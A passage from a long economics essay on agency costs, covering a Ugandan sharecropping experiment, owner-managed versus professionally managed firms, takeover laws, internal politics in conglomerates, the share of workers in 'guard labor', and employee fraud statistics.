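| Peanuts | $22 | +$33 |
| Tomatoes | None | +$8 |
| Beans | $16 | +$5 (within chance) |

The tenants' own hours hardly changed. They invested more, brought in family and friends, and moved toward riskier crops. Peanuts, tomatoes and maize depend heavily on rain in this region, while beans are safer. Harvests in the 75 percent group were more than twice as sensitive to the weather. Burchardi and colleagues estimate that greater use of inputs explains about half of the increase in output. Greater risk-taking could explain nearly all the rest, though they had to infer the likely return on risk from research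 on fertilizer and hybrid seed elsewhere.

The 60 percent estimate is uncertain, with a standard error that implies a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 20 to almost 100 percent. The gain was 69 percent in the first season and 27 percent in the second, when tenants learned of their new terms three months late because of administrative problems. The women in the study were also better educated than most Ugandan tenants, and those with more schooling responded more strongly. Adjusting for this difference in education could reduce the estimated effect by about 40 percent.

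The difference was much smaller in tenants' own reports of their harvests. Underreporting doesn't obviously explain this, since tenants who kept only half had more to gain from hiding crops, which would have made the reported difference larger. The students' figures are probably still better, because the same method gave estimates close to actual harvests on other Ugandan farms where nobody had a reason to hide anything.

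### Who gains from a larger share

If a half-share tenant's output is set at 1, the landlord and tenant each get 0.50. With a 75 percent share for the tenant, output is 1.60, of which the landlord gets 0.25 × 1.60 = 0.40 and the tenant 1.20. The tenant's crop income rises by 140 percent and the landlord's falls by 20 percent. A landlord who cares only about his own income will therefore keep the half-share contract, even though it produces less.

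The tenant could in principle pay the landlord to accept a smaller share of the crop. In the experiment the landlord lost about $10 a season, so giving the tenant a 75 percent share in return for a fixed fee of $15 would have left both better off on average. But the tenant would owe the fee even if the crop failed. Banerjee and colleagues show that when tenants are too poor to pay in a bad year, a landlord may do best by taking a share of the crop in good years, although this weakens the tenant's incentive. The women in Uganda had average savings of more than $120, which would have covered the fee, so fear of risk may have been a bigger obstacle for them than lack of money. They may also not have known how much more they would grow with a larger share.

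### Extrapolating to full ownership

No tenant in the experiment kept the whole crop, so any figure for full ownership is an extrapolation. The simplest assumption is that output is proportional to *s*^*k*, where *s* is the tenant's share of the crop. Raising the share from 50 to 75 percent multiplies the share by 1.5 and output by 1.6, so 1.5^*k* = 1.6 and *k* is about 1.16. Full ownership doubles the half share, which would multiply output by 2^1.16, or about 2.2. The loss share on half shares would then be 55 percent of attainable output.

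The extra crop takes extra effort and inputs, so welfare depends on the surplus, which is the value of the crop minus the cost of the effort and inputs used to grow it. Suppose each unit of effort costs the tenant the same amount, and output varies as effort to the power *a*. Marshall's stopping rule then implies that the tenant's total cost is *a* × *s* × output, and that *k* = *a*/(1 − *a*). With *k* at 1.16, *a* is about 0.54.

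| | Half share | 75 percent share | Full ownership (extrapolated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1.00 | 1.60 | 2.23 |
| Cost of effort and inputs (calculated) | 0.27 | 0.64 | 1.20 |
| Surplus | 0.73 | 0.96 | 1.03 |

Full ownership more than doubles output but raises the surplus by only about 41 percent. Most of the gain in surplus comes before the tenant's share reaches 75 percent. Going from 75 to 100 percent adds 0.63 to output but only 0.08 to the surplus, because the tenant's extra work is by then barely worth the effort. The result does not depend on effort having a constant cost. In Banerjee and colleagues' model, each extra unit of effort costs more than the one before, and their equations imply that moving from half shares to full ownership doubles output and raises the surplus by a third.

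The 41 percent may still be too low for Uganda. The calculation assumes that tenants more than double their effort and inputs when their share rises to 75 percent, but the measured increases were mostly much smaller. Allowing for a moderate dislike of risk, Burchardi and colleagues estimate that a half-share tenant would need a guaranteed $45 to $55 a season to be as well off as one with 75 percent. That is far more than the landlord's loss of $10.

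The 2.2, by contrast, looks high. Shaban compared sharecropping with full ownership directly and found a 16 percent difference in output after controls. If his tenants kept half the crop, the same formula gives a gain in surplus of only about 5 percent. Indian landlords may have watched their tenants more closely than BRAC did, and some certainly shared the cost of inputs. In both countries output increases much more than surplus, so treating the increase in output as the cost of sharecropping overstates that cost.

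### From small farms to large organizations

Burchardi and colleagues compare the tenants in their study to entrepreneurs and corporate executives, who also choose how much to invest and how much risk to take. None of the tenants who simply kept half the crop grew tomatoes, much as Jensen and Meckling's manager loses interest in new ventures. A landlord's accounts would not show the income lost as a result.

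The formula cannot describe ordinary employees. On these numbers, someone who keeps 1 percent of what he adds would produce about half a percent of what an owner would, and no firm could survive that. Most employees keep none of what they add and still do their jobs, because of supervision, the risk of dismissal and their own sense of duty. The piece-rate studies measured the effect of adding stronger incentives to such controls, whereas BRAC's tenants had little supervision during the season and could respond with fertilizer, helpers and different crops as well as effort.

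Poor farms may also have more room for improvement than most firms. Only 28 percent of the half-share tenants used any fertilizer, so a stronger incentive could lead many of the rest to adopt a well-known technique. A company that already uses standard equipment has less to gain in this way.

It is also easier to reward a tenant for her own work than to reward an employee of a large organization for theirs. The tenant farms one plot, and apart from the weather its output depends mostly on her. In a large organization many people contribute to the same product, so if they all split a share of the profits, each receives very little of what they personally add. A new contract can raise one tenant's share from 50 to 75 percent, but no contract could give each of a thousand employees 75 percent of what they produce together.

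## Managers who are not owners, and politics inside firms

A chief executive who owns 1 percent of a company has much the same incentives as a tenant who keeps 1 percent of the crop, but his decisions affect the work of thousands of other people. If he keeps an outdated factory open to avoid a quarrel, its workers go on producing less than they could elsewhere. Economists can't count such decisions the way Safelite counted windshields, so they compare firms run by their owners with firms run by other managers.

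### Owner-managed firms as a benchmark

Ang and colleagues used the firm run by its only shareholder as their baseline of zero agency cost at the top, though its employees may still shirk. They took data on 1,708 corporations from a 1992 survey of small American businesses and looked at two ratios. Operating expenses divided by sales should rise if a manager spends freely on himself. Sales divided by assets should fall if he works less or buys things the firm doesn't need. In firms with an outside manager, operating expenses took up about 5 percentage points more of sales than in firms run by a shareholder, and each dollar of assets brought in about 9 percent less in sales. Agency costs were also higher where the manager owned a smaller share or where more of the shareholders had no part in management.

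Gogineni, Linn and Yadav, in *Vertical and Horizontal Agency Problems in Private Firms*, repeated the comparison with more than 42,000 British companies. They called a firm owner-managed if its managers together held at least 99 percent of the shares, and they matched firms by industry and size. Operating expenses were 37.3 percent of sales in the owner-managed firms and 40.8 percent in the others, a gap of 3.5 percentage points.

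Gogineni and colleagues also looked at conflict among shareholders. A controlling shareholder can have the company employ his relatives, or buy supplies at a high price from another business he owns, while the smaller shareholders bear part of the cost. They assume that this cannot happen where all the owners have equal stakes. The last column below divides their ratio of earnings (before interest, tax and depreciation) to assets by their ratio of sales to assets.

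| Private firms | Operating expenses / sales | Sales / assets | Earnings / assets | Earnings / sales (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner-managed, equal stakes | 34.5% | 2.28 | 13.2% | 5.8% |
| Not owner-managed, equal stakes | 35.6% | 2.19 | 12.7% | 5.8% |
| Owner-managed, unequal stakes | 37.9% | 2.15 | 11.3% | 5.3% |
| Not owner-managed, unequal stakes | 41.7% | 2.07 | 9.8% | 4.7% |

Separating management from ownership adds only about 1 percentage point to the expense ratio when the owners have equal stakes. Unequal stakes alone add 3.4 points, and the two together add 7.2, more than the sum of their separate effects. Gogineni and colleagues suggest that a controlling shareholder picks managers who will serve him, and that each tolerates the other's spending. A second large shareholder seems to restrain them. Operating expenses averaged 48 percent of sales in firms where the second-largest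 stake was small, and 38 percent where it was large.

These gaps look less like waste when compared with the earnings in the last column. Firms with both problems spend 7.2 percentage points more of their sales on operating expenses, but they earn only about 1 point less. They must spend a smaller share of sales on other things, such as materials, which offsets most of the difference, apart from any depreciation that the earnings figure leaves out. For example, a firm that spends more on design and advertising can often charge more for goods made from the same materials, so its expense ratio can be higher without any waste.

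Gogineni and colleagues estimate that in 2006 agency problems added £82 billion (5.6 percent of national output) to British firms' operating expenses and cut their earnings by £47 billion (3.2 percent of national output). Even if all the £82 billion was waste, recovering it would multiply national output by only about 1.06.

Listed companies account for almost two-thirds of the £82 billion, and the evidence on them is the weakest. The median listed company earned 29 percent less on its assets than a similar private firm, but the mean was 138 percent lower, so the average listed company was losing money. The sample includes London's junior stock markets, where young companies raise money before they have much to sell. Gogineni and colleagues tried to correct for such differences by predicting which firms were listed from the proportion of listed firms in the same area and industry. They estimated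 that a listing raises operating expenses by 66 percentage points of sales, more than a typical private firm's entire operating expenses. Managers' extravagance could hardly explain an effect that large. More likely, areas with many listed firms also have many young companies that spend heavily in the hope of later sales.

Pay also complicates the measurement. An outside manager's salary counts as an operating expense. A British owner-manager in those years could usually save tax by taking most of his income as dividends, which are not an expense. His firm would then report lower expenses and higher earnings even if he worked no harder than an outsider. Gogineni and colleagues also found that executives earned about 35 percent more in firms with unequal shareholders than in otherwise similar firms. If those executives are paid more than their work is worth, the excess is a transfer from the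 shareholders, not lost output.

Owners also choose whether to hire a manager. Someone with a simple business can run it himself, but an owner with a complicated business or no talent for management will look for help. Owners who stay in charge may manage badly. *Principal Costs*, an article by the legal scholars Zohar Goshen and Richard Squire, treats the mistakes and conflicts of owners who keep control as a cost that firms weigh against the cost of unfaithful managers. On that view, a firm run by its sole owner has losses too, so it can't serve as a zero baseline for total losses. The difference in performance between it and a professionally managed firm is the agency cost minus whatever the professional does better.

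Small firms may also be a poor guide to large ones. Singh and Davidson (2003), in *Agency costs, ownership structure and corporate governance mechanisms*, applied the same approach to large listed American companies. Managers with larger stakes got more sales out of the company's assets, but larger stakes did not significantly deter excessive discretionary expenses. Jensen and Meckling's example suggests why, since their manager would spend $148,000 on comforts if he owned 2 percent of the firm and still spend $145,000 if he owned 5 percent.

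### Following the same manager over time

Bianchi and Luomaranta avoided most of these problems by following firms through changes in who owned and ran them. In *Agency Costs in Small Firms* (2021), they used official records of about 110,000 Finnish companies from 2006 to 2014. They measured value added per worker, which is roughly a firm's sales minus its purchases from other firms, divided by its number of workers. Value added includes both wages and profits, so it does not change if a manager takes his income as salary instead of dividends or overpays himself at the shareholders' expense.

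Bianchi and Luomaranta compared the same chief executive at the same firm in different years and found that productivity was 1.9 percent higher in the years when the executive held a majority of the shares, as agency theory predicts. In a simple comparison across firms, those whose chief executive was the majority owner had lower productivity than the rest, but that comparison mixes very different kinds of firm.

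A chief executive might buy a majority of the shares because he expects a good year. To rule this out, Bianchi and Luomaranta looked at changes unrelated to the firm's prospects, including those caused by illness in the chief executive's family. When a chief executive resigns because his wife is ill, ownership and management separate if he was the majority owner and keeps his shares, and combine if he was an employee and the majority owner replaces him. The researchers identified illness from health insurance payments to spouses who did not work at the firm. They estimated that having the majority owner as chief executive raised productivity by about 2.8 percent, and got similar results from chief executives' own illnesses and retirements. Changing the chief executive had no such effect when ownership and management stayed combined or stayed separate.

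The extra output seems to come from chief executives working harder. Those with a majority stake held fewer posts at other firms and took fewer days off, while their firms' investment and acquisitions did not change significantly. The true effect could be somewhat larger, because the researchers may have misidentified some chief executives. The records identified the chief executive explicitly in only 7 percent of firms, and in 41 percent the researchers assumed that the highest-paid worker was the chief executive.

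A gain of 2.8 percent corresponds to a loss share of just under 3 percent. The effect was largest in private firms with 51 to 250 employees. In listed companies, productivity was lower when the chief executive owned a larger stake, perhaps because the stake also made him harder to dismiss. The Finnish figure is therefore good evidence about private firms but little evidence about large listed ones.

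### Takeover laws and buyouts

The managers of a listed company have to worry that an outsider will buy it and replace them. In the 1980s many American states passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder. The laws applied to companies incorporated in the state, wherever their factories were. *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2003) could therefore compare plants in the same place whose parent companies had different legal protection from takeovers.

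Protected managers raised wages, especially for white-collar workers. They closed fewer old plants but also opened fewer new ones, and productivity and profitability fell. Closing a plant is unpleasant and opening one is a lot of work, so Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that these managers mainly wanted an easier life, rather than bigger companies as economists had often assumed.

The higher wages largely transfer money from shareholders to employees, but the fall in productivity is a net loss. *Do Entrenched Managers Pay Their Workers More?*, by Cronqvist, Heyman and colleagues, also found that chief executives with more control pay their workers more, and differences in productivity did not seem to explain it. The extra pay went particularly to workers near headquarters and those close to the chief executive in rank, the employees whose displeasure the chief executive would feel most.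 Chief executives entitled to a larger share of the company's profits were less generous.

Giroud and Mueller (2010), in *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?*, found that the takeover laws hurt performance where companies faced little competition but had no significant effect where competition was strong. But the laws are an imperfect experiment. Karpoff and Wittry (2018), in *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments*, point out that some companies lobbied for the laws that protected them, and that other defenses and court rulings affected how much protection a law gave.

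A leveraged buyout strengthens discipline on managers. A private equity firm buys a company, largely with borrowed money, and usually gives its managers a bigger stake. Interest payments leave them little spare cash. In *The Economic Effects of Private Equity Buyouts*, Davis, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2019) compared thousands of American buyouts with similar companies and found that output per worker rose 8 percent more at the buyout targets over two years. In a 2014 study, they traced productivity gains from buyouts mainly to closing less productive plants and opening more productive ones, which protected managers had avoided doing.

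The 8 percent is probably too high as a measure of agency cost in the average company. Private equity firms choose targets they think they can improve. They may also bring in more capable managers, in which case part of the gain comes from skill rather than better incentives.

### What a structural estimate assumes

All of these comparisons work only if some firms have less conflict than others. In a structural estimate, economists instead model how a self-interested manager would behave and find the degree of self-interest that best fits the behavior of real firms. *Corporate Governance and Capital Structure Dynamics* (Morellec, Nikolov and Schürhoff, 2012) does this with corporate borrowing.

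Companies can deduct interest from their taxable profits, so shareholders should want them to borrow until the risk of bankruptcy outweighs the tax saving. Most companies borrow much less than this trade-off implies. In a model by Morellec and colleagues, the manager owns some shares but also diverts a fraction of the cash that remains after interest. More debt leaves less cash to divert, so he borrows less than the other shareholders would like. The larger the fraction he can divert, the less he borrows. They found that agency costs averaging 1.5 percent of the value of the shares were enough to explain how little companies borrow.

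The estimate assumes that managers' private aims explain the missing debt. If companies also avoid debt to keep borrowing capacity for emergencies, the estimate is too high. But the model also takes operating income as given, so it leaves out the cost of a manager who runs the business badly because he wants a quiet life. The money that managers divert is mostly a transfer to them, and the tax saving that shareholders miss goes to the government. The loss of output within the model is therefore smaller than 1.5 percent, and the model excludes the losses that Bertrand and Mullainathan found.

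Habib and Ljungqvist, as cited by Depken and colleagues, compared American companies with their best-performing peers and found an average shortfall of $1,432 million, or about 16 percent of potential value. That is roughly ten times the structural estimate by Morellec and colleagues. Habib and Ljungqvist attribute the whole shortfall to agency costs, including any part that comes from less able managers, while Morellec and colleagues count only the agency costs needed to explain why companies have so little debt.

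### Influence costs

Managers also compete with one another. Suppose headquarters has money for one new laboratory and two division heads want it. Each can spend weeks on presentations, flatter the chief executive, or leave unfavorable numbers out of a report. Milgrom and Roberts (1988) analyzed such behavior in *An Economic Approach to Influence Activities in Organizations*. Influence costs are the time and effort people spend trying to sway decisions in their own favor, the bad decisions that result, and the distortions an organization accepts to discourage such efforts.

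A standard model of contests by the economist Gordon Tullock gives a sense of the possible size. Let *V* be what the laboratory is worth personally to each division head, and suppose each one's chance of getting it equals his share of the total lobbying. If he puts in effort worth *x* and his rival puts in *y*, his expected gain is

*V* × *x*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*.

When each manager chooses the best response to the other's spending, each spends *V*/4. If the laboratory is worth $40,000 to each of them in prestige and future pay, they spend $20,000 between them. With *n* contenders the total is *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*, so four would spend $30,000. These amounts depend on how much the managers value winning, not on how much the choice matters to the company. If the two sites are equally good, the company gains nothing from the lobbying.

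Organizations can reduce lobbying by making decisions harder to influence. An airline that assigns routes by seniority gives its crews no reason to lobby for them, and loses little because it hardly matters to the airline who flies where. Promoting by seniority also prevents lobbying, but the company will sometimes pass over the best candidate. Managers who refuse to listen to lobbying also miss useful information that employees often have, and company accounts don't record any of these losses.

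### Capital inside conglomerates

Companies record how much each division invests, so economists have looked for influence costs in those records. *Opening the Black Box* (Glaser, Lopez-de-Silanes and Sautner, 2013) uses the planned and actual budgets of one large multinational. When the company had an unexpected inflow of cash, more powerful and better-connected managers received more of it. They then invested too much, and their units later performed worse.

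Connections can bring better information as well as favoritism. In *Divisional Managers and Internal Capital Markets* (2013), Duchin and Sosyura found that division heads at large American companies received more capital if they had social ties to the chief executive. These ties made investment less efficient where shareholders had little control over management, but more efficient where outsiders found the company hard to understand, presumably because the chief executive could learn more from people he knew.

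*The Cost of Diversity* (Rajan, Servaes and Zingales, 2000) examined American conglomerates from 1980 to 1993 and found that those whose divisions had very unequal prospects tended to move money toward the weaker divisions. In the paper's model, headquarters does this partly to keep those divisions cooperative. But a division has no share price, so researchers usually judge its prospects from the share prices of independent firms in the same industry. *Is It Inefficient Investment That Causes the Diversification Discount?* (Whited, 2001) corrected for errors in this measure and found no remaining evidence that conglomerates misdirect capital.

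Ozbas and Scharfstein (2010) found in *Evidence on the Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets* that conglomerate divisions in industries with good prospects invested less than independent firms of similar size, age and profitability. The difference was greater where top managers owned little of the company. Errors in measuring an industry's prospects would not obviously make the difference depend on managers' ownership, so conglomerates probably do misdirect some capital.

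If conglomerates waste capital, investors should value them at less than the sum of their parts. Berger and Ofek (1995) tested this in *Diversification's Effect on Firm Value*. Suppose a company has two divisions with sales of $100 million each, and independent firms are worth one times their sales in the first division's industry and two times their sales in the second's. The two divisions should then be worth $300 million together. If the company is worth $258 million, it trades at a discount of 14 percent. Berger and Ofek found an average discount of 13 to 15 percent.

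Much of this discount may have existed before the companies diversified. Graham, Lemmon and Wolf (2002), in *Does Corporate Diversification Destroy Value?*, followed several hundred companies that added new lines of business. The companies' value fell relative to the benchmark, largely because they had bought businesses that were already cheap for their industry. Campa and Kedia (2002), in *Explaining the Diversification Discount*, allowed for differences between companies that choose to diversify and those that don't. The discount shrank, and in some of their estimates it became a premium. Villalonga (2004), in *Diversification Discount or Premium?*, also found a premium, using census records of each company's establishments instead of the divisions that companies choose to report.

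In *Effects of Corporate Diversification on Productivity*, Schoar (2002) found that conglomerates' plants were more productive than those of independent firms. Conglomerates also paid higher wages, which she thinks may explain why investors valued them less. To that extent, the discount is another transfer, in this case from shareholders to workers. But companies became less productive on balance when they diversified. The plants they bought improved, but their existing plants got worse, perhaps because managers shifted their attention to the new ones. Such a shift could happen even if everyone in the company wanted the same thing.

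Even if the dispute over the discount were settled, most influence costs would remain unmeasured. Conglomerates are compared with single-business companies, which also have internal politics. In a drug company with one line of business, for example, research teams compete for money and managers compete for promotion. The comparison can therefore reveal only the additional politics that come with diversification.

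## The share of workers who supervise and guard

Monitoring is easier to measure than office politics because many people do it for a living. Bowles and Jayadev counted these workers, using the term guard labor for work that enforces claims and discipline rather than producing goods and services. They build on the economist Vilfredo Pareto, who wrote in 1905 that people either produce goods or appropriate goods that others have produced. Bowles and Jayadev add the work of preventing such appropriation, which includes the work of a night watchman.

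### The labor-discipline model

The count rests on the same model that explains efficiency wages, in which the employer sets pay and monitoring and the worker weighs effort against the risk of dismissal. He works harder until

marginal cost of effort = (reduction in the risk of dismissal) × (*v* − *z*),

where *v* is what keeping the job is worth to him and *z* is what he could expect if he lost it. Closer monitoring makes him work harder because his risk of dismissal then depends more on his effort. A higher wage has the same effect because it raises *v*.

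The employer raises wages and supervision until another dollar spent on either would add only as much effort as the average dollar does. If an hour of labor costs $30 in wages and $3 in supervision and yields 100 units of effort, the average dollar yields about three units, so the employer stops when another dollar of either would add about three.

At that point, moving a dollar from supervision to wages would leave effort and the firm's costs unchanged. But the extra wage is a transfer to the worker, while the supervisor's time could have produced something. Bowles and Jayadev conclude that employers rely too much on supervision and too little on wages.

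The model also has a government, which sets taxes and the level of employment. Taxes pay for police, prisons and the defense of the borders. When more people have jobs, there is less theft, but workers fear dismissal less, so employers have to pay more for the same effort. Bowles and Jayadev assume that the government chooses the combination of taxes and employment that makes the owners' wealth grow fastest, which leaves some people out of work and others in prison.

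This measure of guard labor includes prisoners and the unemployed, although neither group guards anyone. The threat of dismissal works only if dismissed workers risk unemployment, and the threat of punishment works only if some offenders go to prison. Keeping both threats credible means losing these people's labor. The measure is too broad in one respect, since it includes people who are between jobs.

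In Bowles and Jayadev's model, supervisors raise output by getting people to work harder. A firm that dismissed them all would lose more than it saved, much as the repair shops lost revenue when the owner stopped collecting checklists. Econlib (2007), an economics website, objected that firms could make money by doing without supervisors if they only took what workers produce, but this doesn't apply to the model. Econlib preferred the view of the economic historian Douglass North, who put "transaction processing" at half of American output and thought that supervisors made production more efficient.

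### How many Americans do guard labor

Bowles and Jayadev put guard labor at 26.1 percent of the American labor force in 2002. Supervisors made up 15.7 percentage points of this, the unemployed 4.8, guards and prisoners together 4.1, and the military 1.5. The guards included police, court staff and prison staff, and the military share included civilian defense employees and the makers of military equipment.

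Guard labor makes up about one in five employees, not counting prisoners and the unemployed. Bowles and Jayadev compare this to the wear on buildings and machines, which equals about a tenth of American output. Economists subtract that wear when they calculate net income, and Bowles and Jayadev suggest also subtracting the cost of maintaining a society's institutions.

In 1890 the total was 6 percent. More than half of the rise since then came between 1929 and 1948, when the estimated share of supervisors rose from 1.4 to 9.8 percent. The figures for 1890 and 1929 use the Census category of managers and administrators, while the 1948 figure uses official job descriptions. The two sources agree well in later years, but the change of source may explain some of the increase.

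Most of the total depends on who counts as a supervisor. For 1979, Bowles and Jayadev went through descriptions of more than a thousand jobs and picked those that mainly involve supervising people, which gave 11.7 percent of the labor force. They checked this against surveys by the sociologist Erik Olin Wright, who had asked workers what authority they had over others:

| Authority reported, United States, 1980 | Share of the labor force |
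|---|---|
| Decides subordinates' tasks, tools or pace of work | 19.7% |
| Can affect their pay, promotion or dismissal | 15.4% |
| Can do so without anyone's approval | 12.4% |
| Both directs their work and can affect their pay, promotion or dismissal | 10.6% |

The 11.7 percent is near the bottom of this range, so it is probably not an overestimate. But job titles do not identify supervisors very well. More than half of professionals and technicians told Wright that they supervised somebody, while 15 percent of managers did not.

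Petach and Wilson (2024), in *The Rise of Guard Labor in the United States*, found that guard labor rose from 19.5 percent of the labor force in 1950 to 29.4 percent in 2017. They count only occupations, so the comparable figure from Bowles and Jayadev is one in five, not one in four. They also found that an increase in supervisors lowered the wages of workers who do not supervise. The labor-discipline model predicts this, because an employer who monitors workers closely can get the same effort for less pay.

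Official job categories give much lower figures. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), 7.2 percent of the 155.5 million jobs it covered in May 2025 were in management. The Bureau lists first-line supervisors separately, including 1.2 million in food service and 0.8 million in construction. Security guards, police officers and correctional officers together held 1.5 percent of the jobs. These figures leave out the armed forces and the self-employed.

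Bowles and Jayadev have also used a narrower definition, reported by the economist Hart-Landsberg, that counts police, security guards, the military and weapons makers but no workplace supervisors outside the protective services. This group numbered 5.2 million in 2011, a little over 3 percent of the labor force. The published estimates therefore range from about 3 to almost 30 percent, mainly because only some include supervisors.

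### Differences between countries

Bowles and Jayadev also compared rich countries, leaving out police and private guards because they lacked data on them. Guard labor ranged from about a tenth of the labor force in Switzerland to more than a fifth in Britain and the United States. Supervisors accounted for much of the difference, making up 4.4 percent of employees in Sweden and about three times as much in the United States. Wright's surveys suggest that this is more than a difference in job titles, since 39 percent of American craft workers had authority over somebody, compared with 10 percent of Swedish ones.

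Industry does not explain all of these differences either. In surveys of African manufacturers, supervisors made up 9.5 percent of employees in Zambian food processing but 1.8 percent in Ghanaian food processing.

In the model, unemployment can partly replace supervision, because both make workers more afraid to slack. The United States had 50 percent more supervisors than Spain or Greece but less than half the unemployment. Countries with more unequal incomes also had more guard labor, with a correlation of 0.91 among the few that had complete data. Bowles and Jayadev think people resist inequalities they consider illegitimate, which makes such inequalities expensive to enforce, but they stress that these correlations don't establish a cause. Kufenko and Geloso (2017), in *Inequality and guard labor, or prohibition and guard labor?*, propose the war on drugs as another cause. They argue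 that it erodes trust, so employers spend more on supervising workers and protecting themselves.

Bowles and Jayadev warn against taking the comparison with Switzerland too literally, because ordinary people also enforce rules and nobody counts the time they spend on it. An American kept awake by a neighbor's party may be more likely than a Swiss to call the police instead of the neighbor. Earlier societies also relied more on gossip and ostracism, so some of the growth in guard labor since 1890 may reflect a shift of enforcement from ordinary people to specialists. Workers who aren't supervisors or guards still do some of this work inside firms, as Safelite's installers did when they pressed careless colleagues to improve or resign.

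### Foremen, teachers and soldiers

A foreman makes sure that people work, but he also solves technical problems and coordinates their tasks, which would be necessary even if nobody shirked. A head count puts all of his time in one category. Wright's figures allow a rough division. They show that 19.7 percent directed others' work, including 10.6 percent who also had power over pay, promotion or dismissal. The remaining 9.1 percent were probably mostly coordinating. Even the 10.6 percent must have spent some of their time on coordination and training.

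*The Value of Bosses* (Lazear, Shaw and Stanton, 2012) studied a large service company where computers did much of the monitoring, recording how long each of 23,878 workers took with every customer. The company still employed one boss for every nine workers, mainly to teach and motivate them. Workers changed bosses three or four times a year, so the researchers could compare the same worker's output under different bosses. They estimated that an average boss added about 1.75 times as much output as an average worker, roughly in line with the difference in pay. About a quarter of a particular boss's effect on a worker remained a year after the worker had moved to another boss. That part looks like the result of teaching, since workers who worked hard only because a particular boss was watching would presumably stop once they moved.

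If this company is typical, automatic monitoring removes the need for only some supervisors. Shared goals would remove the need for more of them, because workers would need less motivating, though they would still need someone to explain a new product.

Teachers are hard to classify because they pass on skills but also teach children to turn up on time and follow instructions, often in the same lesson. Bowles and Jayadev mention this overlap but leave teachers out of their count. Teaching and library jobs make up almost 6 percent of American employment, so if a tenth of that work served to instill obedience to rules, counting it would add about 0.6 percentage points to the guard labor share. A country that instills such norms well may later need fewer guards, and its guard labor share would then understate the work that goes into securing obedience. Some of these norms would be useful even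 to people with identical aims, since punctuality saves time at any meeting and drivers need to agree on which side of the road to use.

Soldiers who face a foreign army do not discipline anyone in their own country, although they are easy to classify as guards. Bowles and Jayadev's model includes a government that taxes profits to defend the borders, even though the model describes a closed economy with no foreigners. The military's share of the American labor force fell from 5.4 percent in 1966 to 1.5 percent in 2002, which probably has more to do with the Cold War than with how Americans behave at work. John Stuart Mill lamented in 1848 that so much of the world's effort goes into "merely neutralizing one another". Agreement within one country cannot end that waste, because even if all Americans shared the same goals, they would still want an army as long as other countries had one.

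A store is in a similar position. Employees who shared the owner's goals would not steal, but customers might, so the store would keep its guard at the door. How much guard labor would disappear therefore depends on how many people share the goals:

| | Share of US labor force, 2002 | If the members of one firm shared its goals | If everyone in the country shared the same goals |
|---|---|---|---|
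| Supervisors | 15.7% | Discipline would end in that firm, but coordination and training would remain | The same in every firm |
| Unemployed | 4.8% | Little change | Mostly people between jobs |
| Guards and prisoners | 4.1% | Only guards who watch employees would go | Few would remain |
| Military | 1.5% | No change | No change |

Suppose 16 of every 100 people in a firm are supervisors and they spend half their time on discipline. Shared goals would then free 8 percent of the firm's labor for production, which would multiply output by about 1.09 if freed supervisors produce as much as anyone else. The figure of half is a guess. If supervisors spent all their time on discipline, the multiple would be 1.19.

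Moving everyone in guard labor except the military into production would free 24.6 percent of the country's labor force and raise output by about a third. This is an upper limit on the gain from ending guard labor, because people would still need coordination, training and time to change jobs. But the limit covers only the labor used for enforcement, not the output lost despite it, such as the trees that Shearer's planters left unplanted on a fixed wage.

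## Fraud and theft by employees

Some employees steal despite supervisors and guards. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, defines occupational fraud as the deliberate misuse of an employer's money or property to enrich oneself. This definition includes claiming pay for hours never worked, but excludes working slowly.

Every two years ACFE surveys its members about cases they have investigated. The latest edition, ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and divides them into three types:

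| Type | Example | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misappropriation of assets | A bookkeeper pays invoices from a company she has made up | 90% | $100,000 |
| Corruption | A buyer takes a kickback from a supplier | 45% | $150,000 |
| False accounts | A manager records sales that never happened | 6% | $1,000,000 |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because many cases involve more than one type. A buyer who takes a bribe, for instance, may also approve invoices for goods that never arrive.

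The $1,000,000 for false accounts is the amount by which the accounts were wrong, rather than a loss. ACFE asks for this amount because the actual losses fall on many different people and are hard to add up. A company that reports $1 million of imaginary sales has not lost $1 million. Investors who overpay for its shares do lose money, but whoever sold them the shares gains it.

Losses rise steeply with rank. The median fraud by an owner or executive cost $475,000 and lasted 23 months, compared with $50,000 and 8 months for an ordinary employee. Executives have access to more money, and they can often overrule the people who are supposed to check on them.

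### What the examiners counted

The 2,402 cases cost more than $3.4 billion in total. The mean loss was about $1.46 million, 14 times the median of $104,000, so a small number of very large frauds account for most of the money. Half of the cases cost $104,000 or less, so together they cost at most about $125 million, under 4 percent of the total. A similar calculation from ACFE's quartiles shows that the costliest quarter of cases made up at least 87 percent.

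Even the mean is too low, because ACFE trims the largest losses before calculating it, partly so that nobody can identify the cases. In 2026 it reduced the top 2.5 percent of losses to the 97.5th percentile. For its *Report to the Nations* (2018) it trimmed only the top 1 percent, and the mean was $2.75 million while the median was $130,000. The trimming matters a great deal, since ACFE's *Report to the Nation on Occupational Fraud and Abuse* (2006) mentions nine cases of at least $1 billion each, which together are more than twice the whole 2026 total.

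The cases are also far from a random sample of frauds. ACFE asked each examiner for the largest case they had investigated since January 2024, and 29 percent of the examiners had handled more than 20 cases in two years. Each of those examiners left out at least 20 smaller frauds. The investigation also had to be complete and the examiner reasonably sure of the culprit, so the survey misses undiscovered frauds and the much smaller thefts that supervisors dealt with on the spot. The average case of employee theft in American stores cost $1,552 in 2020, according to *Retail Thieves Follow the Money to Multichannel Fraud* in the trade magazine Security Management.

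The survey is therefore more useful for learning how large frauds work than for estimating how much organizations lose. To calculate a rate of loss, ACFE would need to know the revenue of all the organizations in which its members might have found a fraud, including those where they found none.

### The 5 percent figure

ACFE's best-known statistic is that organizations lose 5 percent of revenue to fraud each year. This is the median answer when ACFE asks examiners what percentage they think a typical organization loses, and is not calculated from the cases.

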